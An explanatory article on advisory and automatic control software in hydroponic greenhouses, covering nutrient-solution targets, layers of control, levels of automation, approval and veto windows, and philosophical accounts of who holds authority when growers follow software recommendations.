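# Advisory AI in hydroponic farming: recommendations, control and the question of authority

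## How a hydroponic farm is controlled

Hydroponics is growing plants without soil. The roots take water and fertiliser together from a nutrient solution, usually inside a greenhouse or another closed building where machines also regulate the air and the light. Computers have run those machines for about fifty years. In a modern greenhouse, a computer already opens the vents and waters the crop, so the grower does not make every decision. Newer software can also help set the targets for the machines. It can recommend targets to the grower, set them unless the grower objects, or set them alone.

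### Roots without soil

Roots can hang in the nutrient solution or grow through an artificial substrate such as perlite, rockwool or coconut fibre (Oklahoma State University Extension, *Electrical Conductivity and pH Guide for Hydroponics*). Lettuce nearly always grows without substrate because covering the floor with it and replacing it for each crop would be too expensive. Farms grow more than twenty heads per square metre and harvest four to eight crops a year (van Os, Blok and colleagues, 2020, *General Cultivation Manual Jordan*). In the nutrient film technique, a thin layer of solution runs down a sloping trough past the roots, and the plants soon dry out if the flow stops. In the deep flow technique, the plants sit over 10 to 20 cm of solution and never dry out, but their roots can run short of oxygen. Tomatoes, cucumbers and peppers stay in place for months, typically on slabs of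 rockwool or coconut fibre, with a dripper for each plant.

Some of the solution, called the drain, runs out of the bottom of the slab. An open system discards it, while a closed, or recirculating, system collects and reuses it, which saves water and fertiliser but lets unwanted salts build up. Greenhouse Grower's *Manage pH And Soluble Salts In Hydroponics* advises growers with closed systems to "bleed" the reservoir now and then by replacing part of the solution with fresh water.

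pH changes more slowly in soil than in water or rockwool, which gives growers more time to correct a mistake. The Greenhouse Grower article reports that when potted bedding plants were switched to a very acidic fertiliser, the pH took about a week to move by 0.5 to 1.0 units. In hydroponics, it reports frequent changes of 1 to 2 units in a day.

### What the farm measures and adjusts

Growers monitor the solution by measuring its electrical conductivity (EC) and pH. EC indicates the total dissolved salts and is measured in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). pH measures acidity, which affects how easily the roots can take up nutrients. EC doesn't distinguish between salts, so a solution can be at its target EC even when much of its salt is sodium and chloride. Growers therefore also send samples to a laboratory every week or two.

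Growers can start from published target ranges. Oklahoma State University Extension lists EC and pH for 26 crops, UF/IFAS Extension in Florida gives a normal range for drain, and the University of Kentucky (2026) sets air and light limits for lettuce. Greenhouse Canada covers humidity in winter.

| Quantity | Example target | What changes it | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC | Lettuce 1.2–1.8 mS/cm; tomato 2.0–4.0 mS/cm | Fertiliser concentrate, fresh water | Oklahoma State University Extension |
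| pH | Lettuce 6.0–7.0; tomato 6.0–6.5 | Acid, base, type of nitrogen fertiliser | Oklahoma State University Extension |
| Solution temperature | 22–24 °C | Heating or cooling the tank | Oklahoma State University Extension |
| Irrigation and drain | Drain of 10–20% of the water applied | Timing and volume of each watering | UF/IFAS Extension |
| Air temperature | Lettuce at most 24 °C by day, 18 °C by night | Heating, vents, screens | University of Kentucky |
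| Humidity | Air with room for 3–7 g more water per cubic metre | Heating and venting together | Greenhouse Canada |
| CO2 | Outdoor level or higher | Dosing with gas, vents | – |
| Light | Lettuce 12–17 mol per square metre per day | Lamps, shade screens | University of Kentucky |

These numbers are less firm than they look. For lettuce, Oklahoma's range starts at pH 6.0, while Greenhouse Grower notes that hydroponic growers often aim for about 5.5 to keep trace nutrients available. For temperature, Alabama Cooperative Extension System's *Greenhouse Lettuce Production* (2022) gives 24 °C by day and 18 °C by night as the winter optimum for growth, but adds that this may not be optimal for energy costs and that nights can go down to 13 °C or lower. Someone has to choose the settings, partly on the basis of cost.

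### Three layers of decision

Control engineers sort greenhouse decisions by how fast they have to happen. Van Henten found in *Greenhouse climate management* (1994) that earlier work mostly used two layers, one for crop growth and one below it for the climate. *A Hierarchical Control System for Maximizing Profit in Greenhouse Crop Production*, by Rodríguez, Berenguel and Arahal, describes three layers, with production planning on top. The three-layer scheme is more useful for questions of authority because its top layer holds the commercial decisions.

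In the lowest layer, equipment holds setpoints over seconds to minutes. A setpoint is a target value, such as 20 °C or a given EC. The climate computer, an on-site controller, runs the heating, vents, screens, lamps, CO2 and irrigation. It compares sensor readings with the setpoints and adjusts the equipment to bring the readings closer to them. It can also follow rules that change a setpoint automatically. In an example from van Os and colleagues, the temperature at which the vents open rises by up to 3 °C as sunlight strengthens from 600 to 1,000 watts per square metre, because a brightly lit crop can use the warmth. If the wind reaches 12 metres per second, the vents move to a storm position that protects the structure.

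The middle layer is the choice of those setpoints, over hours to days. Growers currently choose them themselves, based on the state of the crop and their own experience, according to *AGROS* (Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a Dutch project on autonomous greenhouses. The Government of Ontario's *Spring preparation in the greenhouse* gives a typical rule of thumb, which is to keep the greenhouse warmer on sunny days and cooler on cloudy ones, since heat without light makes thin plants, and to use the 24-hour average temperature to set the speed of growth. How often to revisit the setpoints is also a judgement. The experts who ran one cucumber crop in the AGROS project fine-tuned climate and crop management every 14 days, which was often enough for most of the season but too slow for the first six weeks, when the plants were developing and setting their first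 fruit.

The level above this is the crop plan and the commercial goal, which cover weeks to months and determine which variety to grow, when to plant and when to sell. A program can't easily supply these. For example, the program that Rodríguez and colleagues designed for tomatoes in southern Spain calculates temperature setpoints for a whole season, but only after the user enters a harvest date, an expected sale price and the likely cost of fuel and electricity.

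van Os and colleagues want one person on the farm to carry overall responsibility for the crop, day and night, with the mandate to put solutions into practice. They also recommend an outside adviser who visits every two weeks. So an adviser with opinions and no hand on the controls is a familiar figure in greenhouses, and was one before anybody wrote software for the job.

### The lowest layer has been automatic for decades

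In the 1950s Dutch growers worked heating and vents by hand, imperfectly because the weather kept changing. Kooistra's *Developments in the control of growing conditions in Dutch glasshouse horticulture* (1986) reports that automatic analogue controllers won general acceptance during the 1960s. The computer first appeared at a Dutch horticultural fair in 1974 and surprised researchers as much as growers, according to Gieling's *Commercial Greenhouse Computersystems*. Seventeen firms were selling analogue controllers at the time, and within two years five producers were selling computers. The Dutch company Hoogendoorn built 150 units of one early model, the TUCO. HortiDaily's *Climate computer pioneer reflects on half a century with Hoogendoorn* describes a grower from those years who had a screen put in his bedroom so that he could watch the greenhouse climate from home. By 1986, Kooistra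 counted more than 4,000 climate computers in the Netherlands.

People are also bad at this layer, at least where the solution changes fast. Greenhouse Grower reports two lettuce experiments in Ohio. In autumn 2008 the researchers corrected pH by hand two to three times a day, and it often climbed a full unit above target within a few hours. For the spring 2009 crop they installed a controller that measured and corrected each tank minute by minute. The average head went from 119 to 162 grams, though spring weather may explain part of that. More tellingly, a higher EC setpoint, which is a middle-layer choice, made little difference until a machine was controlling the lowest layer properly. With hand dosing, 1.8 mS/cm gave almost no more yield than 1.4, but with the controller holding pH it gave 17% more.

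Researchers who want far more automation tend to leave the lowest layer of control unchanged. In *A Cascaded Economic Model Predictive Control Approach to Greenhouse Climate Control* (2025), Panagopoulos, McAllister and colleagues note that greenhouses still run mainly on rule-based controllers, which growers and suppliers trust as reliable and safe. Their design keeps that controller and adds an optimising program above it to set the climate limits. In a simulated lettuce greenhouse, this performed about as well as a program that controlled all the equipment directly.

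The dispute over authority is therefore about the upper two layers, where growers have had little help. Manufacturers sell control systems with hundreds of settings and teach growers how to adjust them, but van Straten, van Willigenburg and colleagues complain in *Optimal Control of Greenhouse Cultivation* that there is no integrated instruction on when or why to do so. Advisory software is meant to provide that guidance.

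### One day on a tomato farm

At 5:30 in the morning, the production manager at Lufa Farms (2024), a greenhouse company in Montreal, checks the weather and adjusts the greenhouse controls. On a sunny spring day, the lamps stay off and the curtains open gradually. Software may advise at this stage by turning the forecast into proposed temperatures, lamp hours and curtain times. It can also look further ahead. Peter Ling of Ohio State University points out that several cloudy days in a row mean less light and a crop that needs less water. A grower who knows that cloudy weather is coming can change the irrigation and lighting before the plants suffer.

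The crew arrives at 6:00, disinfects hands and boots, and reads its tasks off a board. Software may propose these tasks, for example which rows to pick or how many fruits to leave on each truss (the cluster in which tomatoes flower and ripen).

Irrigation starts up to two hours after sunrise. NSW Department of Primary Industries' *Principles of daily irrigation periods* (2009) divides the day into four periods. In the first, small, frequent waterings wet the substrate until it drains. In the second, which lasts a few hours, the aim is a target drain EC, with larger waterings to lower it and smaller ones to raise it. In the third, which starts around midday, the aim is a target drain volume. In the fourth, after the last watering, the slab dries down until morning. On many farms the climate computer starts each watering once enough sunlight has accumulated since the last one. Software may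 advise on the start time, the volume of each watering and how much sunlight should trigger it.

On a dull winter day, the air can become too humid. Greenhouse Canada recommends keeping the heating pipes warmer from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., with a minimum of 50 °C on dull days compared with 40 °C on bright ones. If necessary, it also recommends heating with the vents open to drive moisture out. This burns fuel to keep the crop active, so pipe temperature is also a natural thing for an advisory AI to recommend.

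By the afternoon, the grower can check the drain. According to UF/IFAS Extension, a drain EC more than about 1 mS/cm above that of the feed indicates that salts are accumulating and the crop needs more water. Too much drain calls for less water. Grower2Grower's *Target Figures* leaves the interpretation to the grower, who weighs variety, crop age and season before changing the strategy. Software may also interpret the same data and propose when to stop irrigating. Greenhouse Canada's *Understanding the effect of early stop time and volume/radiation on EC behaviour* suggests irrigating until outside light falls to between 250 and 200 watts per square metre. In a commercial greenhouse, this point came about an hour and a half later on a bright day than on a dark one.

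Toward evening the climate computer lowers the temperature gradually so that water doesn't condense on the plants. The last recommendation of the day is how low the temperature should go, which matters because a cool night conserves the sugars that the crop made in the light. The equipment then runs unattended overnight, when a recommendation is of little use unless someone is awake to act on it.

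Advice at the top layer, such as a harvest forecast or a proposal to change the planting plan, might come only once a week or once a season.

### What people still measure and do by hand

Sensors measure the air and the solution well but the plant itself less well, so some of the software's information still comes from people measuring plants by hand. LetsGrow.com's *Crop Registration app manual* recommends that tomato growers measure at least ten representative plants every week, preferably on the same day, with a caliper, a marker and a measuring tape. They record the thickness of the stem 10 cm below the tip, the week's growth, the height of the top flowering truss, the leaves and the state of each truss. *Measurement quantity and frequency*, from the greenhouse software supplier Source.ag, gives twenty plants a week as the ideal.

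Even the AGROS trial, whose purpose was autonomous growing, relied on people for some of its data. Dieleman and colleagues kept manual crop measurements so that a failed sensor could not upset crop decisions, and a person entered the drain percentage. Machines are starting to take over some of this work. Wageningen University & Research's *Tomato grower has a new buddy* describes the Plantalyzer, a self-driving cart with six cameras that travels along the rows and records the number, size and ripeness of the tomatoes.

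Handling the crop is harder to automate than measuring it. The University of Arizona's *Tomato Morphology and Plant Steering* (2026) shows that a greenhouse tomato is a vine with a single main stem, which carries leaves, trusses and side shoots in a regular pattern. In practice, though, the plant is a tangle that changes every week. A worker has to find the unwanted side shoot among the leaves and remove it without harming the growing tip next to it. Workers also make mistakes when handling the crop, and the LetsGrow.com manual has a category for trusses and fruits they broke or dropped. In AGROS, the software could set the fruit-pruning strategy for one compartment, but workers still had to do the pruning.

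Lettuce is much easier to mechanise than tomatoes because each plant is a single head in a trough. Van Os and colleagues show fully mechanised farms where machines space the troughs as the plants grow and move them to the harvesters. On such a farm, a recommendation about spacing could go straight to a machine, whereas on a tomato farm a crew has to carry out a recommendation about pruning.

### Three computing methods

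Software for the upper two layers mainly uses three methods, each of which can produce either a proposal on a screen or a signal to the climate computer.

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular greenhouse and its crop that software keeps up to date with measurements from the real greenhouse. A grower or a program can use it to test several strategies before applying one to the real crop.

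Model predictive control simulates the coming hours or days and chooses the best sequence of actions. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and recalculates, so that forecast errors don't accumulate.

Reinforcement learning produces a control rule by trial and error, rewarding a program for actions that bring the greenhouse closer to a goal. Because this takes millions of attempts, developers train the program in simulation and use only the trained controller in the greenhouse.

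## From suggestion to automatic control

All three methods produce a number, such as a vent temperature, an irrigation time or a dose of fertiliser. However the program calculated it, the same dose can be advice shown on a screen or a command sent straight to a pump.

An advisory system produces only recommendations, which have no effect on the crop until a person approves them or carries them out. Under automatic control, the system's output reaches the equipment without a person's approval. This distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is. A simple timer that switches on an irrigation pump is automatic control, while an elaborate digital twin that only produces a morning report for the grower is advisory.

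### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put the arrangements between advice and control in order came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles, including the mechanical arms that recover objects from the seabed. They placed the ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer on a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later writers usually follow, these are roughly:

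1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
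9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are advice in the ordinary sense. At level 5, a machine carries out the action, but only after approval, so this still fits the definition of a recommendation. From level 6 up, the computer acts even if nobody responds.

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), adds a level 6.5, which Inagaki and colleagues had found to be missing in 1998. At this level the computer announces an action and then carries it out, with no chance of a veto. This can be useful on a farm, where a worker with an arm in a tank would want a warning before the pump starts, even without a button to stop it.

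### One tank, seven messages

Suppose a 1,000-litre tank of nutrient solution has a measured EC of 1.6 mS/cm and the target is 2.0. The farm keeps its fertiliser as two concentrates, A and B, because the calcium in one would form solids with the sulphate and phosphate in the other if they were mixed undiluted. If 10 litres of each raise the tank's EC by 2.0, then 1 litre of each raises it by 0.2. The EC is 0.4 too low, so the tank needs 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 litres of each. This is an estimate because EC doesn't rise in exact proportion to the fertiliser added.

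Software could handle this correction in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the grower sees | Level | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Tank EC is 1.6. Target is 2.0. | 1 | EC stays at 1.6 |
| List of options | Add 2 litres each of A and B; or add 1 litre of each and measure again; or wait for the next refill. | 2–3 | EC stays at 1.6 |
| Single recommendation | Add 2 litres each of A and B. | 4 | EC stays at 1.6 |
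| Request for approval | Ready to dose 2 litres each of A and B. Approve or reject. | 5 | EC stays at 1.6 |
| Action with a veto window | Dosing 2 litres each of A and B at 14:10. Press Stop to prevent this. | 6 | The pump doses at 14:10 |
| Action reported afterwards | Dosed 2 litres each of A and B at 14:00. EC is now 2.0. | 7 | The pump has already dosed |
| Silent action | Nothing, unless the grower opens the log or the program is set to send a message. | 8–10 | The pump has already dosed |

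The request for approval and the veto window differ by only a few words on the screen. But if the grower is in the packing shed without a phone, the tank stays at 1.6 with the request for approval and goes to 2.0 with the veto window.

A person at the tank may also have information that the program lacks. For example, a worker may have just poured in 2 litres of each concentrate by hand, and the sensor still reads 1.6 because the solution hasn't mixed yet. Adding another 2 litres of each would take the tank to about 2.4. To get back to 2.0, the farm would have to replace a sixth of the solution, about 167 litres, with fresh water, and more if that water contains salts. An hour at 1.6 is unlikely to hurt the crop, so for this tank it's better to wait for a person than to risk dosing twice.

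### Approval, veto windows and overrides

Approval is a person's explicit act that releases a proposed action. Until someone performs it, the pump stays off.

A veto window is a period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise happen. It works only if somebody receives the message, understands it and can reach the stop button in time. A system that gives ten minutes' notice at three in the morning, to a phone on silent, is in practice running at level 6.5 or 7.

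A person overrides the system when they replace or cancel what it proposed or did. As well as rejecting a dose outright, the grower can reduce it from 2 litres to 1, stop the pump halfway or switch the pump to manual for the rest of the week. Cancelling a dose before the pump runs leaves nothing to correct, but afterwards the only remedy is dilution.

Nuclear engineers have written some of the most careful definitions of these arrangements, since a regulator has to check control rooms against them. In NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing the screens and controls of nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. "Consent" corresponds to approval, but sources define "exception" differently. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for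 Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, use it for a veto window, in which the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it in time. In the NRC guidelines, it means that the automation runs more or less by itself until it meets specific circumstances, when operators must approve the critical decisions.

The NRC illustrates its version with a reactor start-up. Under operation by consent, the automation completes one sequence of steps and stops so an operator can check the result and authorise the next sequence. Under operation by exception, it checks each sequence itself and continues, stopping only if something unexpected happens.

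The two designs would work differently on the tank. With a veto window, the grower gets a message before every dose. With an exception rule like the NRC's, the pump might dose up to 3 litres without approval, and wait only if the calculation calls for more or the last dose failed to raise the EC. The exception rule sends far fewer messages, and it would catch a broken sensor or an empty concentrate tank if its limits were well chosen. It wouldn't stop the pump from dosing again just after a worker has dosed by hand, because 2 litres is an ordinary dose. A grower whose supplier offers control "by exception" should therefore find out which of the two the supplier means.

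The NRC's scale draws on *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, in which O’Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) hold that people should generally be in charge of automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over. They accept that automation must sometimes start an action itself, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, because people can't do it reliably in the time available. The greenhouse equivalent is the rule that moves the vents to their storm position in high wind without waiting for approval.

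### Four stages of a decision

The alert in the tank example is at level 1, the same as having no computer, even though a machine has measured the solution, compared it with the target and detected a shortfall. Choi and Kim regard this as the main limitation of the ten-level scale. The scale has a single dimension, so it can't describe a system that automates most of the analysis and leaves the action to a person.

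Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with the problem in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation:

- **Gathering information.** A sensor in the tank reads 1.6.
- **Analysing it.** A program compares the reading with the target of 2.0, checks whether the sensor is plausible and works out how far the solution has drifted.
- **Selecting a decision.** The program or the grower settles on 2 litres of each concentrate rather than 1 litre or a wait.
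- **Carrying it out.** A pump or a worker adds the concentrate.

Two farms can automate different stages even if, on both, a person has to act before the calculated dose reaches the crop. On one, software does everything up to the decision, so automation is high in the first three stages, but a worker pours in the concentrate with a measuring jug. On the other, only the last stage is highly automated. The grower dips a hand-held meter into the tank, works out the dose on paper and types it into a pump that delivers that amount.

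A greenhouse can also automate the decision while people still gather some of the information, such as the drain percentage in the AGROS trial. The person who enters that figure doesn't choose the strategy but can change it by making a typing error.

The stages also show where an advisory system has influence without control. If the analysis has treated a faulty sensor reading as real, the grower can choose freely among 2 litres, 1 litre and waiting, but the right response, cleaning the sensor, is not among the options.

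Choi and Kim merge information gathering and analysis because designers usually automate them together. This gives them separate scales for information, decision support and action. The simplification also makes sense for a greenhouse, provided that somebody remembers which measurements still come from people.

### Do the levels help anyone?

Researchers have hoped to use levels of automation to predict how people perform. They often predict that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found support for this prediction.

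Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of those 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. They combined the results of those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, which gave 15 correlations between the degree of automation and outcomes such as performance, workload and awareness. Twelve of the correlations were zero, and two of the other three concerned routine performance and had opposite signs.

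Their cases from industry count just as strongly against the scale. Several airlines based policies on fixed levels of automation, then dropped them after concluding that the policies assumed a linear hierarchy "that does not exist". Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. In oil drilling, an engineering group spent five or six meetings on the levels. When its speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone there found them useful, nobody said yes.

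As in a cockpit, different tasks in a greenhouse can have different levels of automation. On the same afternoon, the heating may run automatically while changes to the lighting need approval and the pruning plan is only a suggestion. A single level for the whole farm would be meaningless, so it makes more sense to describe each decision separately.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model he helped to create and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Despite their criticism, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the evidence may support predictions for simple work. Dosing one tank probably counts as simple work, but steering a whole greenhouse through a season probably doesn't. Their criticism applies most strongly to using the levels to predict human performance, and less to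 using them as a vocabulary for who acts and when.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make a different criticism, based on self-driving cars. They argue that the levels describe who does what but neglect how the person and the machine work together. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the driver mainly to watch the car and take over suddenly if it fails. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up that kind of monitoring for long. According to the paper, Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation".

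A grower usually has minutes or hours to respond when a tank's EC is wrong, so having to take over suddenly is less of a worry than it is for a driver. Monitoring is still a problem. If a system opens a veto window before each of forty small doses a day, the grower has to watch for the one bad dose among them, and people are bad at this.

Canellas and Haga note that under the standard for cars, manufacturers assign the automation level according to what they intended, and nobody measures it. Likewise, the label "advisory" or "autonomous" on a greenhouse product reflects its design, and the farm may use it differently.

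### Two tests

Two questions get closer to what happens on the farm. They apply to one decision at a time, whatever the supplier calls the product.

The test for whether a system suggests or controls is what happens if the person does nothing. If the equipment carries on as it would have without the software's output, the system is only suggesting. If the proposed action goes ahead, it's automatic control, even if the person had time to veto it. The test shows what the software can do by itself, but not whether ignoring it is safe. When a grower ignores a recommended night temperature, the climate computer keeps holding the old one, which may be worse for the crop.

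Choi and Kim draw their most important line one step earlier, between a system that only recommends and one that acts after approval. They call this the tipping point, because the operator changes from a controller into an approver and the system gains the ability to act. The line makes sense if the worry is a malfunction, because once software can switch on the pump, a bug could register an approval that nobody gave. With a system that only recommends, a worker still has to add the dose by hand. But if the question is who has the say, the better dividing line is whether the system acts when the grower doesn't respond, since a grower who has to approve each dose can still prevent one by doing nothing.

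A fully automatic system can still let the grower change its goal. In the tank example, the grower sets a target EC of 2.0 and a silent doser maintains it. The grower can change what the doser does all day by typing in 1.8. Growers have worked this way for decades, which is why a climate computer doesn't feel like a rival.

Suppose the software sets the target itself, at 2.4 to maximise yield, and requests approval for each dose. The grower can reject every dose, but if nobody on the farm can edit the target, the same request will come back every hour. This system passes the silence test but still leaves the grower with little say over how the crop develops.

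The goal of an automatic system depends on the layer of control. For the equipment, the goal is a setpoint. Software that chooses setpoints has a broader goal, such as profit, yield or low energy use. A supplier may let growers adjust every setpoint and still keep to itself the formula that weighs yield against fuel. Anyone asking about the goal should therefore specify which program they mean, and ask whether the grower, the farm's owner or an engineer at the supplier can change it.

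### Hard cases

If the approval screen opens with the box already ticked but the grower must still press a button to confirm, this is still approval, though a weak form of it, because no dose is given without the press. If the tick takes effect by itself at a set time, the grower has only a veto window, since the dose goes ahead unless they stop it. The NRC's guidelines for computerised procedures call for users to acknowledge steps with an action such as pressing a key, partly because this keeps them aware of what is happening. A tick that takes effect by itself removes that action. Whether a hurried click on "confirm" counts as a decision is a separate question, more about authority than about how the system is built.

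In some systems, a worker opens and closes valves on the software's instruction. *Design and User-Centered Field Evaluation of an Accessible Precision Irrigation Tool* (2026) describes an example from open-field farming, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested in Jordan. The tool calculates a watering schedule and sends phone notifications to open or close particular valves, with a reminder every five minutes until the user confirms or the scheduled watering ends. It is still advisory, because water flows only if somebody turns the valve, and users were free to skip or postpone any instruction.

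The same app could act as an automatic controller on a farm where the manager has told workers to follow every recommendation it displays. Workers who may not refuse are, for this purpose, part of the equipment, so the test is what happens if the manager does nothing. In this case, the water flows. The test therefore has to specify whose inaction counts, and it should be someone who is free to refuse.

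Users could edit details such as the crop type, the planting date and the flow rate of the drippers. These edits made the calculation more accurate and changed the schedule, but they didn't change the program's aim, which was to meet the crop's need for water efficiently.

A grower can approve a week's strategy at once. On Monday the software proposes holding the tank at 2.0 until Sunday, with no single dose above 3 litres of each concentrate, and the grower approves. The strategy was a recommendation because it would not have started without that approval. On Wednesday the pump adds 2 litres without anyone approving the dose, which makes it automatic control. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different decisions. This case is like the reactor start-up, except that one authorisation covers the whole run instead of each sequence needing its own.

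How much control the grower hands over depends on the terms of the approval. Approving a week with a fixed target and a cap on each dose is close to choosing an ordinary setpoint. The grower hands over much more if the software may also move the target, even if the approval takes the same press of a button. The terms should also cover what happens if the grower forgets to approve the next week. An approval meant for one week becomes permanent if the old strategy continues by default, but it expires if the system returns to settings the grower chose earlier.

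The usual roles can be reversed, so that the grower advises and the program decides. *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained with simulated grower advice or feedback. Every hour, it changes the temperature and CO2 setpoints and the ventilation of a simulated lettuce greenhouse. In the versions where the grower's input directly affects the program's choices, that input is used with a set probability, and otherwise the program follows its own rule. If the grower gives no input, the program still acts. The designers also fixed its goal, which is the value of the lettuce's growth minus the cost of heat and CO2, with a penalty when the climate leaves its permitted range. This is automatic control because the grower can influence the program but can't veto its actions or change its goal.

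## What authority an adviser can have

If a pump stays off until a grower presses a button, the software only suggests a dose. But if the grower presses the button every time without checking the suggestion, the software determines every dose. Whether such software has any authority depends on what "authority" means.

### Right, power and knowledge

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. On most farms the owner has it and passes some of it to a hired grower. Practical authority is the power to settle what actually happens, whoever has the right. Expertise only means being better placed to know the answer. A visiting crop consultant has expertise but no formal authority, and has practical authority to the extent that the grower follows the consultant's suggestions.

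The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can have the right to decide while another has practical authority, which the paper calls "real authority". A boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate proposes one. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss learns this, they choose the project they like best. Otherwise, they approve the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E) × e.

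Suppose a grower faces 30 decisions a week and has time to look into 6 of them, so E is 0.2. The software finds a useful proposal for 90% of the decisions, so e is 0.9. The software then settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, or about 22 a week, even though the grower could have rejected every proposal.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, as long as their goals don't conflict too badly. They find that overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, and both are common in a greenhouse during a heatwave.

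### Counsel and command

Hobbes complains in *Leviathan*, his 1651 book on government and obedience, that people confuse advice with orders because both use the words "do this". Someone who commands gives no reason beyond their own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons drawn from the benefit to the listener. The message "Lower the night temperature to 16 °C" is counsel if the reason is that two dull days have left the crop short of sugars, and a command if the worker who reads it must obey because the manager wants it done.

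Hobbes concludes that a person can be obliged to obey a command but not to follow counsel, because whoever ignores good counsel suffers the harm themselves. He makes an exception for someone who promises to follow counsel, since the promise turns it into a command. This exception matters a great deal on farms with creditors. His reason is also weaker on a farm than in his examples. If a hired grower ignores good advice, the owner loses money and the crew may lose work, so other people understandably want a say in whether the grower follows it.

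He also says that a good counsellor's first qualification is having no interests that conflict with those of the person advised. He distrusts advisers who urge too much, because he takes it as a sign that they are serving themselves. That suspicion seems misplaced when an irrigation app repeats a reminder because a valve is still open, but it is reasonable when a fertiliser company's app keeps urging growers to use more fertiliser.

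Hobbes says that where infallible rules exist, like those of geometry in building, someone who knows the rule gives better advice than any amount of experience can. Where there is no such rule, the most experienced person is the best adviser. Calculating how much water will dilute a tank to its target EC comes close to following such a rule, while steering a tomato crop through a dark November depends more on experience.

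### When a directive replaces the reasons

Hobbes's distinction doesn't settle when a person ought to do as an adviser directs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked for decades on a more general version of that question, which he describes in *The Problem of Authority* as what could justify subjecting one's will to another's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out Raz's account. One person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first person's directives than by judging those reasons directly. A grower's reasons might include a healthy crop, a low fuel bill and a delivery promised for Friday. Raz also holds that the directives should rest on those same reasons, not the authority's own.

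The most disputed part of Raz's account is his claim that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma 2007) quotes him as writing that an authority's decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others". Suppose a grower favours a night temperature of 18 °C and the software recommends 16 °C, partly to save fuel. A grower who adds the recommendation to their own reasons might settle on 17 °C. A grower who treats it as Raz describes sets 16 °C and doesn't weigh the fuel bill again, since the program has already counted it.

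Authority of this kind depends on the person and the subject. The same program could have it over a novice but not an expert, and on irrigation but not pruning. Raz also excludes matters in which it's more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

Himma objects that people can usually benefit from expert advice without surrendering their judgement. A patient can give a doctor's opinion great weight and still think about it. He makes an exception for people who can't competently assess the advice, because second-guessing it could lead them to a disastrous mistake. He says it is an empirical question how common this is.

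The exception is awkward for new growers because the less they know about the crop, the stronger the case for simply following the software, but the harder it is for them to tell whether its advice is reliable. An experienced grower can check the advice against the drain figures and the look of the plants, so giving it "great weight", in Himma's phrase, suits them better.

### The argument that advice carries no authority

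A supplier could reassure a nervous grower like this:

1. An advisory system cannot change the crop without a human act.
2. Whoever performs that act decides.
3. Whoever decides holds the authority.
4. So the system has none.

Almost by definition, an advisory system can affect the crop only through people, but that includes what they stop doing. A grower who relies on an alert for low EC may stop checking the tank. If the EC then drops but a faulty reading prevents the alert, the plants go short of nutrients without anyone having approved anything.

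The claim that whoever performs an act also decides on it has another problem. Suppose a grower in their first season with cucumbers receives a recommendation to change the balance of potassium and calcium in the feed. They don't know enough to assess it, and the next laboratory results are a week away. They press approve. The grower has decided to trust the program but has not decided for themselves what the balance should be.

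The supplier can answer that choosing whom to trust is a real decision, one people make whenever they see a doctor. This answer is good but incomplete. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out that a patient would prefer a more effective treatment that doctors can't explain to a less effective one that they can. But it adds that trust in doctors rests partly on their sharing the patient's interests, and that the interests behind a computational system often differ from those of the people it affects. So the grower has authority over whether to use the program, at least while they could realistically stop, but the program determines the recipe.

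Suppose a farm manager knows the crop well and could reject the AI's advice with good reason. The head office requires a written explanation for each rejection, which takes 20 minutes, while approval takes one click. Rejecting five doubtful recommendations would take 100 minutes and leave five documents for someone to find if the crop failed. The manager still has the formal right to reject the advice, but the company's procedure discourages using it.

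It's fair to ask managers to explain rejections, since some are careless, but they can approve recommendations just as carelessly without explaining anything. A company that wanted the manager's judgement could ask for the same explanation for a few random approvals.

**Software that shows only one option** narrows the grower's choice even when they have the time and knowledge to judge that option. Suppose the program compares 200 climate strategies and displays only the one it ranks highest. The grower can accept it or keep the current settings, but may never learn about the fourth-ranked strategy, which they would have preferred. They could work out an alternative and enter it, if the screen allows it, but they would then be doing much of the work the software was supposed to save them.

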